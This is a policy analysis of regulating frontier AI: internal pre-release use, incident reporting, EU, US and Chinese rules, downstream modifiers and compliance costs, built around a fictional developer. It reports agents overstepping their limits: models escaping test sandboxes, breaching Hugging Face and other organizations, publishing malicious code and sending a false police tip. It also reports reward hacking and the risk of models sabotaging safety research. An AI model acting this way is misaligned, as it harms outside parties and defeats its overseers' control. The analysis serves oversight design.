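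A model's rank also depends on which danger is tested. Google's newest Gemini models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating but were among the strongest against prompt injection. For an agent that reads strangers' emails, resistance to prompt injection may well matter more. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend that test designers map what they can and can't measure and use better measures of probability.

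Complaints from users suggest that cheating is only a small part of the problem. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labeled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and only 6% as reward hacking, and it rated 3.4% of the reports as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, many of which come from programmers' forums, and they don't show how often agents work properly. Still, a regulator that tested only for cheating would miss most of these complaints.

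The tracker compares models, but a license for Porter would cover a product with particular tools, limits and approval steps. With good controls, even a mediocre model can be safe enough for a narrow job, while a good model can be risky if a careless company gives it too much access. Vaid's experiments also suggest that a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat in a group. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A regulator could start with the public scores, then spend most of its testing time on Porter itself, using a fake inbox, a fake bank and several copies running at once.

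## Models used inside the company before release

Larkspur plans to sell access to Heron from March 1, 2027, but its staff will use the model long before that. Suppose its engineers let an early version write and run code from November 20, 2026. A rule that applies only from release would not cover the first 101 days of this use, when Heron might write much of Larkspur's software, run experiments for its successor and go through many thousands of tests.

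Developers also often switch off an internal model's safeguards to measure what it can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in one hacking test, a model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also considered the risk that a model would use its access to tamper with the company's own systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

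### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, looking for answers to a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the site's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents also used accounts on four other services.

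OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the attack, so a law that applied only from release would never have covered it.

The first warning came on May 26, when agents got unintended internet access during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand its significance, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on July 21, eight weeks after the first internet access. OpenAI then locked away the research model and paused some training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that another internal model got limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused some training.

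OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

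The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic discovered them in late July, notified the organizations it could reach on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. A wider review brought the number of incidents to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

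Anthropic briefly stopped its internal hacking tests and paused riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has since added monitoring that can block an escape attempt and end the test. It also mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, so government testers can evidently have the same problem as companies.

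On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. The company called the impact of these cases minimal. In one, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

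A test model had also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. A White House task force now considers it mandatory for AI companies to report and fix such incidents, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force's statement specified no penalties.

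In several of these cases, the developer didn't know what had happened for weeks or months. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery is useful, but it doesn't apply until somebody looks at the logs and finds the incident.

### What American law would require

California's S.B. 53 places light requirements on internal use. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

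California's incident rules may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another rule, which covers models that use deception to subvert their developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But lawyers could argue about whether agents that got around network restrictions had deceived anyone.

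The federal FRONTIER Act would probably cover such an attack more clearly. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning injury. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use.

Both laws rely on the developer to recognize the danger. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead have government evaluators test a model before internal deployment. Congress would need to define "internal deployment" carefully. Kwon and Casper's definition, for example, leaves out models still in development. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation of a research model, so tests under that definition would have come too late.

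### The EU's research exemption

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. This exemption seems to cover OpenAI's hacking test, particularly for a research model that the company never meant to sell. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. That definition may not include a test in which an agent gets out of the laboratory by accident.

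The European Commission also has some good arguments. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If all testing were exempt, the word "development" would seem to add nothing. Several of the models involved also had customers. OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June, and agents running on a version of it took part in the July attack. A company can hardly claim that a model is unreleased once people are paying for it, though it could argue that the particular test was research on a later version.

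In October the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

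The Commission got its enforcement powers on August 2, after the Hugging Face attack, although the underlying duties had applied to new models for a year. The companies could also argue that it can't fine them for what happened earlier.

A narrow reading of the exemption could also affect people who have never trained a frontier model. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers not covered by the exemption have to follow the same rules as companies like Meta and Google. The Commission could avoid most of this effect by limiting its argument to providers of models with systemic risk, because few universities train models that large.

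### When should the duties begin?

A legislature that wants to cover internal use could choose among several starting points. Critics object that all of them would halt ordinary research, expose trade secrets and be hard to verify.

| Trigger | Effect on research | What a filing could expose | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Small, if the company only has to give notice | The existence and rough size of a training run | Fairly well, from computing contracts and data center records |
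| First internal use | Large, if staff must wait for approval of each version | How the company uses AI in its research | Poorly, because a test version gradually becomes a working tool |
| A capability result | Small for weak models, possibly large for strong ones | Dangerous abilities, and which model is worth stealing | Only with access to the model and the tests |
| First connection to outside systems | Small for sealed tests, larger for agents that need the web | The design of the company's network | Partly, from network logs |

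The start of training is the only trigger that would certainly have come before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May. A notice wouldn't have stopped the agents, but the regulator would have known that a large model was in training and could have asked how OpenAI was containing it. The notice could be a few lines long. The drawback is that a company knows little about a model's abilities at that stage, and many training runs fail.

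A model's first internal use is a more natural time for a safety review. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, thinks it seems practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one. He asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public deployment first, since public use may not reveal what happens when a model has access to a laboratory's research tools.

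Requiring approval for every version would seriously hinder development. If Larkspur produced a new internal version of Heron each week and a review took 30 days, its engineers would always be using a model about four versions old. A more reasonable rule would require review only for the first version that staff use widely and for later versions that are much more capable or get new kinds of access.

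A regulator can use capability results to decide which models deserve attention, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the test meant to measure their capabilities. Precautions that begin only after a model fails a hacking test may therefore come too late. A rule could instead require precautions for any model at least as capable as a specified earlier model. OpenAI now has a similar policy, which requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

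If the first connection to outside systems is the trigger for filing, the law should treat a test environment as connected until someone has checked that it is sealed. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to make this check before every evaluation. Strangers can get hurt once a model is connected, and in the worst incidents the developers thought there was no connection. If Larkspur had to file only when it deliberately connected Heron to the internet, it could run the same kind of test as OpenAI or Anthropic and file nothing because it believed Heron was offline, and Heron could still attack another company.

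A regulator should set general conditions for testing rather than try to approve each test. If an official spent ten minutes on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the work would take 23,500 hours, or about 13 years for one person. The conditions could require a company to seal its test environments, monitor powerful agents while they run, and name someone who can stop a run at any hour.

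These conditions would slow research somewhat, but accidents slow it too. OpenAI says its response to the July attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research." A company that already takes these precautions would lose little under the rule.

The best arrangement is probably a short notice when a large training run starts, general safety conditions for models above a reference level, and an outside review before staff give a new model wide access to the company's own systems. The notice should be confidential because competitors would like to know when training begins. Incident reports need a confidential version too. For example, Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

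### Assessors inside the company

Verification remains the hardest problem, because a regulator who sees only filings depends on what the company has noticed and chosen to write down. Companies could instead give outside assessors access from within. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

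Assessors avoid some of the problems with filings. They can read sensitive documents on site, so fewer secrets leave the building, and research can continue while they work. They can also compare what a company says with its logs. At OpenAI, one team had seen warning signs in May that the managers responding in July didn't fully understand. An assessor who talked to both might have made the connection, though a busy one could easily have missed it.

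Six people reading one transcript a minute would need more than 700 years to get through the 481 million in Anthropic's wider review. They have to choose samples and rely on automated monitoring, which the company usually builds. Part of their job should be to test that monitoring, for instance by staging a harmless escape and measuring how long it takes anyone to respond.

The other difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. Lorica supports giving them access to internal models, but notes that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top ratings. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away. A law could give AI assessors similar protection by letting them report directly to the regulator and requiring the regulator's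 consent before a company ends their access. The regulator could also choose the assessors and pay them with fees charged to developers.

With that protection, on-site assessors could replace most of the detailed filing about internal use. Larkspur would still have to notify the regulator when it started training Heron, because the regulator can't send assessors to a company it doesn't know about. Larkspur would also report anything that went wrong, and the assessors would inspect the rest.

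## Companies that host, build on or modify someone else's model

Outside assessors can watch what Larkspur does with Heron in its own offices. After Larkspur publishes the weights on June 1, 2027, most of what is done with the model takes place at companies Larkspur has never dealt with. Legislators have to decide what, if anything, those companies should tell the government.

### One model, five companies

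Suppose Larkspur uploads Heron to a public download site. Fenwick, a small software company, downloads it, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on two billion tokens of medical notes, and calls the result Heron-Med. A cloud company hosts Heron-Med and sells access through an API. Calder, which makes an app for clinics, uses that API to draft replies to patients.

| Company | What it knows | What it can stop | What it should file |
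|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur (developer) | How it trained and tested Heron | Its own hosted service and its own download page | The full entry for the model |
| Download site | Who uploaded each file, and how often people downloaded it | Further downloads from the site | One contact for urgent requests |
| Cloud host | Which customers call Heron-Med, and how much | Every product that relies on its copy | A contact, and a list of the models it offers |
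| Fenwick (modifier) | What it trained Heron on, and what changed | Its own distribution of Heron-Med | A short entry linked to Heron's, if the change is large or risky |
| Calder (deployer) | Which clinics use the app, and what for | The feature in its own app | Whatever health law requires |

In August a nurse notices that Heron-Med sometimes writes "milligrams" instead of "micrograms," which makes the dose a thousand times too large. The fault came from Fenwick's training data, and Larkspur may never have heard of Heron-Med. Fenwick can train a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The cloud host can switch off its copy within minutes, but this would also cut off customers who use the model only to write billing letters. Calder is the only company that can find out which patients received a wrong dose.

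An official should probably phone the host first, because it can stop the error fastest and name customers such as Calder. If Calder had run Heron-Med on its own servers, there would be no host to call, and the official might not learn that Calder was affected.

Tse and colleagues want companies that host, adapt or deploy models to have their own safety processes, because the developer's controls aren't passed on with the weights. They leave open who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm.

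### What hosts and download sites can reasonably do

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission reads the EU's AI Act to mean that a developer that uploads its model to someone else's site remains the model's "provider," and the site doesn't become one. The provider is the company that owes the duties under the Act. This seems right, since the site didn't train the model and couldn't answer questions about it.

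A download site can still do some things that nobody else can. Tse and colleagues note that when people upload altered copies of a model, the original restrictions on its use don't reliably carry over. A site could require every uploader to name the model they started from, then automatically attach that model's warnings and restrictions to the copy. Some uploaders would lie, but researchers are developing ways to infer the original model from the copy's weights. The site could also use its account records to warn people who downloaded a faulty version.

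It would be unreasonable to make a site as large as Hugging Face test everything it stores. A duty to remove a model after receiving an order that gives reasons is much easier to meet.

Cloud companies offer models through APIs and also rent out servers. When a company offers a model such as Heron-Med through an API, it knows which model it is serving, so it can check that the model has a register entry first. When it rents out servers, it usually can't tell whether a customer is running Heron or a weather forecast without looking into the customer's data, which hospitals and banks pay it to keep private. A law could require companies that rent out servers to verify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, and to cut off a named customer when a court or regulator orders it.

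Tse and colleagues think identity checks and monitoring by platforms and deployers are the main ways left to control a model after its developer publishes the weights. Neither applies to an attacker who owns enough hardware to run the model. But Heron is far too big to fit in an ordinary computer's memory, so many people who wanted to misuse the full model would have to rent servers.

### China's two tracks

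China already distinguishes between companies that run their own model and companies that call someone else's. A company that offers a public chatbot using its own model must complete the full filing procedure, *bei'an*. A company whose app directly calls an already filed model, through an API or otherwise, must register (*dengji*) with the local office of the internet regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026) also requires each app to display the model's name and the filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on its product page.

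More services are now completing registration, the lighter track, than filing. At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 had completed registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, the totals had reached 1,245 and 955. Those ten months added 497 filings and 520 registrations, whereas 2025 added 446 filings and 330 registrations. In September and October 2026 alone, local offices registered 224 apps, compared with 133 new filings.

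In February, Beijing officials said the full procedure had fallen to an average of two months after the city introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants (gmt8press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). An app maker that can avoid the procedure by choosing a filed model has a good reason to do so, which gives developers a reason to file.

The lighter track, read literally, would not help the companies in the example. Heron isn't on China's list, so Calder could not register an app there that called it. Fenwick would probably need a full filing of its own even if Larkspur had filed Heron, because Fenwick has changed the model and offering Heron-Med to the public is hard to describe as directly calling Heron.

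China's system treats a model that has passed review as acceptable in any app. This is fairly reasonable for what China mainly tests, such as whether a model produces banned content, because the results change little from one app to the next. It is less reasonable for errors in drug doses or for apps that let the model make payments.

Compliance is also uneven. In *Has Your Company's AI Been Filed?*, lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) write that people often underestimate the question of whether a company that plugs in a model may launch straight away. In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *Artificial Intelligence Monthly* (2026). The total doesn't separate missing filings from other violations. But both lists together held only 2,200 services in October, so most of those products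 can't have been on either list, though some may not have needed to be.

### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties in the EU

A company that builds an unmodified model into a product in the EU is normally the provider of an AI system, not of the model. If Calder used the original Heron, Larkspur would still have the provider's duties for the model and would also have to give Calder documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this should cover the tasks the model is meant for, technical specifications, integration instructions and information about the training data. Since August 2026, a company in Calder's position has been able to complain to the EU's AI Office if a model provider does not meet its duties, as Gao (2026) reports in *EU AI Regulation Enters the Phase of Substantive Enforcement*.

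The European Commission makes an exception when a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded the EU from the places where people may use its model. If a small company puts that model into an app and sells the app in France anyway, the Commission regards the company as the model's provider. The company would then owe documentation about training that it had no part in and perhaps can't reconstruct.

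A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Heron took 1.12 × 10^26 operations, so the line is about 3.7 × 10^25. The usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token gives these results for three modifications:

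| Modification of Heron | Tokens | Operations | Share of Heron's training compute | Provider under the one-third test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 1,000 short examples | 500,000 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.000001% | No |
| Heron-Med | 2 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.004% | No |
| A very large retraining | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 34% | Yes |

Fenwick is far below the threshold. To cross it, the company would have to train Heron on more than half as much text as Larkspur used in the first stage. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

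If Larkspur keeps the training compute of a model with systemic risk secret and Fenwick cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the line at a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Fenwick would reach that with 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. The line would be lower by a factor of 11 for everyone who modifies Heron, which is odd, because Larkspur's secrecy isn't their fault. The 10^25 threshold may also be due for a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had asked for one.

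A company that makes a significant modification needs documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data that cover only the modification. But Heron is over the threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too. The company must therefore also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the systemic risks itself. The FAQ describes the obligations for a significant modification as limited to documenting it, which leaves out these duties on systemic risk.

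Measuring the change as a share of the original makes some sense, because teaching a large model a given amount of new text takes more computing power than teaching a small one. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, the same job could exceed it on a large model but not on a small one.

The first row of the table shows the obvious weakness. Someone who removes Heron's refusals uses a hundred-millionth of its original training compute, and may make it far more dangerous to the public than Fenwick could. The Commission's answer is partly that the original developer should expect such changes. It justifies the one-third threshold by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will affect systemic risk, which suggests that Larkspur does have to foresee the effects of small ones. This fits the worst-case testing that an open release needs anyway.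 But the person who publishes the modified version still has no duties as a provider.

The Commission could still argue that removing the refusals significantly changed the systemic risk, since the one-third test is only indicative. The FAQ makes that argument harder because it presents the one-third figure as the specific condition. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. It would be clearer to have a separate filing requirement for anyone who deliberately removes a systemic-risk model's safeguards and publishes the result. Most people with bad intentions would ignore the rule, but download sites could then remove unfiled versions without judging how dangerous each one is.

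The test also doesn't address the combined effect of successive modifications. Fenwick might retrain Heron using 20% of its original compute, and another company might then use the same amount to retrain Fenwick's version. Neither company passes the one-third threshold, but their combined 40% is more than enough to produce what the Commission would regard as a significantly different model.

Many companies fine-tune a model through its developer's own service and never hold the weights, which makes it less clear who has modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case, and says control over the weights may be important. If Fenwick had sent its medical notes to Larkspur's fine-tuning service, Larkspur might count as the modifier. That would make sense for safety, because Larkspur could inspect the fine-tuned model and refuse to serve it.

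### Defining substantial modification by rule

The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would leave the definition of "substantial modification" to the new Under Secretary of Commerce. The rule could list particular changes, such as removing safeguards or training a model on dangerous biology, instead of relying on one number, and the Under Secretary could update it as techniques change. But until the rule existed, companies would have to guess which changes count, and a vague rule would lead cautious lawyers to treat every update as substantial.

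The definition might also decide who counts as a developer. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, "counting the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification." A frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model. If the rule treated Fenwick's fine-tuning as substantial, someone could argue that Fenwick had trained a frontier model, even though it contributed only 0.004% of the computing power. Fenwick would then have to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to register, because the July version requires that only of much larger companies.

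The Under Secretary could avoid this result by stating whose computing power counts. The better approach would probably combine the European and American ones. It would set a numerical threshold for large retraining, so that most companies could see at once that they are below it, and list a few risky changes that require a filing whatever their size. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical notes, legal documents or Welsh would not be on the list.

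### New filings when the model stays the same

Some of the most important changes affect how a model is released or used and leave its parameters the same. For example, Larkspur sells API access to Heron in March, then publishes the same weights in June. Calder's app drafts messages in September and starts sending prescriptions to a pharmacy in October.

Under EU law, if the Commission accepts a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission again when any of the facts behind that decision change substantially. Few companies will use this procedure, but a register or licensing law could usefully apply the same principle generally. A company would have to refile when something the regulator relied on is no longer true, even if no one has retrained the model.

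Publishing Heron's weights meets this test. In March, the regulator relied on Larkspur's filters, its monitoring and its ability to switch the model off, none of which will protect people from downloaded copies. Larkspur should report the change before it publishes the weights, and include new tests of altered versions. It could leave the unchanged half of its entry as it is.

Larkspur might object that it announced its plan for an open release in March, so a second filing only gives the regulator another chance to delay the release. The objection is fair if the law lets officials reopen everything. Larkspur could instead file the planned release and its test results in March, then confirm in June that nothing relevant had changed. Legislators could also limit the second review to the risks that open weights add. If Larkspur later closed its download page and only hosted new versions of Heron,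 advance notice seems unnecessary, and it could update the entry afterward.

Current rules only partly follow this logic. The Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run starts, so publishing the weights would not require a second notification. The notification mainly contains an estimate of training compute, which publishing the weights would not change. Larkspur would have to keep its technical documentation up to date and reassess systemic risk before key decisions, which surely include publishing the weights. But it would give the AI Office the documentation only on request, so the office might learn of the release only once it is public. The July FRONTIER Act comes closer, because publishing weights can trigger a new public report, though the report may appear on the day of the release.

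Giving a chatbot tools is harder to regulate because the company that does it often isn't the one that developed the model. Neither Larkspur nor Fenwick knows that Calder's app can now order drugs, so requiring either of them to report it would achieve nothing, and any filing should come from Calder.

Tools also change much more often than weights. If Calder filed whenever it connected another clinic's calendar, the regulator would receive many forms that nobody read. A company should have to file only when a widely used or high-risk product gains a new kind of power, such as moving money, changing official records, running code or ordering medicine. Adding a second pharmacy would not require a filing. Tse and colleagues also propose that developers retest a model after a material change in its tools, which is sensible even when no filing is due.

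Tools that only let a model read information are mostly harmless, with at least one exception. If a regulator approved an open model because its training data left out dangerous biology, connecting the model to scientific databases would undermine the basis for that approval, even though the model still couldn't change anything in the outside world.

### Should every deployer register?

A government could go further and require every business that uses a general-purpose model in a product to register. What happened to Heron-Med is the best argument for this. Products that share a model also share its flaws, and with open weights no company has a list of those products. A register would let officials warn every affected business in an afternoon, as a food regulator might do after finding contaminated flour. It would also help an injured patient find out which model wrote the advice. The work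 seems manageable given China's 955 registrations, at least if the duty covers only apps for the public.

Opponents can answer that deployers are too numerous and too different for one register. A clinic's drug advice and a florist's product descriptions may come from the same model, but officials have no reason to keep the florist's details. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that companies that modify models are also so numerous and diverse that regulating them directly could be impractical and could stifle innovation. Yet these companies can add dangerous capabilities or weaken safeguards, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. According to the paper, governments will likely need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modifications, for instance by restricting which modifications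 people can make. A developer can enforce such restrictions when people fine-tune a model through its own service, but once they have downloaded the weights, it can only forbid modifications in the licence and has no technical means of blocking them.

Under the alternative, the regulator relies on the developer's entry for facts about the model and on existing law for each use. A medicines regulator already knows the clinics, understands how serious a thousandfold dosing error is, and can act whether a model or a pharmacist made it. The July FRONTIER Act allows this approach by preserving state laws that regulate how deployers and users employ AI.

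Sector law has gaps too. A general assistant may give medical, legal and financial advice without clearly falling under the regulator for any of those fields. In the EU, the rules for high-risk AI systems don't start to apply until December 2027, and national governments have been slow to prepare. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

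Suppose 5,000 products use Heron, and 4,000 of them get it through five cloud hosts. If the hosts keep customer lists, an official can warn the makers of 80% of the products by phoning five companies. A universal register could add at most the makers of the other 1,000, who run their own copies. Some of them would register, but a company that wanted to hide its use of Heron would not, and many small ones wouldn't know they had to.

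Registering all these companies therefore seems to add too little. It would be better for every commercial product to name its model, as China requires, and also give the version and a link to the developer's registry entry. Hosts would keep their customer lists and pass on urgent warnings. Companies would register separately only if they modified a model in one of the ways on the regulator's list or used it for something that already needs permission, such as prescribing. A company like Calder would then have to add a line to its product page and follow the health rules that already apply to it.

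Warnings could still miss the 1,000 products on private servers. Download sites can warn the account holders who downloaded the file, but not the people they passed it to. A regulator could also publish notices of serious flaws in a form that software can check automatically, so that a clinic running its own copy of Heron-Med would see an alert the next time its system checked for updates.

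## Administrative burden and who bears it

Larkspur, the fictional developer, could probably complete New York's disclosure statement in an afternoon. Getting a license for its model, Heron, would cost far more, mainly because of the tests and the wait. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) separates administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive ones, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. Building a better filter for Heron would be a substantive cost, and Larkspur might have paid for it even if no law required it.

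| Cost | How it grows | How deployment changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a filing | Mostly fixed, with a short update for each release | Publishing the weights after a hosted launch means another update |
| Testing | With each release that is new enough to need it | Open weights need tests of altered versions, and agents need tests with their tools |
| Outside audit | Yearly, or with each release | Hosted and internal models produce logs that auditors have to sample |
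| Fees | Yearly, or with each application | Little, unless the fee reflects testing time |
| Delay | With each release | A hosted model can earn money in a limited preview, while a public download has to wait for the full review |
| Repeated filings | With the number of governments as well as releases | A host can leave a country out, but published weights reach every country |
| The regulator's staff | With releases, plus continuing supervision | Most work on open weights comes before release, while hosted models need supervision for as long as they run |

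Delay can easily cost more than all other administrative burdens combined. US federal agencies have to write an environmental impact statement before major projects, and O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report that put the price of a statement at $250,000 to $2 million. The average statement took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years, and for a large project that wait probably cost more than the statement itself.

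If Larkspur expects Heron to bring in $300 million in its first year, a 30-day review postpones about $25 million of sales, and some of those customers may sign with a competitor. But if the review runs while Larkspur is still finishing its own tests, it may not postpone any sales.

### Published estimates

The most detailed cost estimate for general-purpose models comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that favors binding rules. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was stricter on these models than the other drafts under negotiation. It assumed that a company would assign five extra employees, paid San Francisco salaries, to internal testing for at least three months per model. Outside experts would cost $3,000 a day, and documentation and a quality management system (procedures for checking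 the company's own work) would cost a flat €360,000.

| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

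The estimated burden of outside testing rises steeply with model size because The Future Society expected 90% of the largest models to fail their first evaluation and need a second, compared with 10% of the smallest.

The percentages are probably too low. Their denominator is the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, which a company can reuse for later models. O'Keefe and Frazier put the cost of a 10^26 training run at roughly $100 million in 2023, and €1.4 million is about 1.5% of that rather than 0.07%. The analysis also leaves out delay. Still, 1.5% is a small expense for a company that can afford such a run.

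Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, when the draft Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so it is of little use for estimating Heron's compliance costs.

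Estimates from that period differed partly because they counted different costs. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that a study by the Center for Data Innovation included a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. The European Commission left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one. The center is part of ITIF, a think tank that technology companies help fund, so its figure is close to an industry estimate. Both approaches could be right for different companies, since a medical software firm has probably had such a system for years, while a startup with ten employees has to build one.

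In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the burden of its proposed rule to carry out the reporting duty in President Biden's order. Companies over the rule's thresholds would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds.

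Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that the bureau's total comes to 333 hours per company if there are 15 companies. With only five, it would be 1,000 hours each. Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that its total was much too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that the rule would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year, though it probably would not have applied to hers.

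Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Officials often relied on an analyst's personal judgment.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates the work New York's law would require by asking several language models to read the bill. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart writes for AEI, a free-market think tank, and opposed the bill. The text he used still required outside audits, which the Legislature later removed. The method is also weak because the estimates are language models' guesses rather than data from companies, and such guesses can vary widely. Three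 models' estimates for the federal reporting rule were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours.

The companies the final law covers can afford even the highest New York figure. At $100 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $281,000, which is less than 0.06% of the smallest company's revenue.

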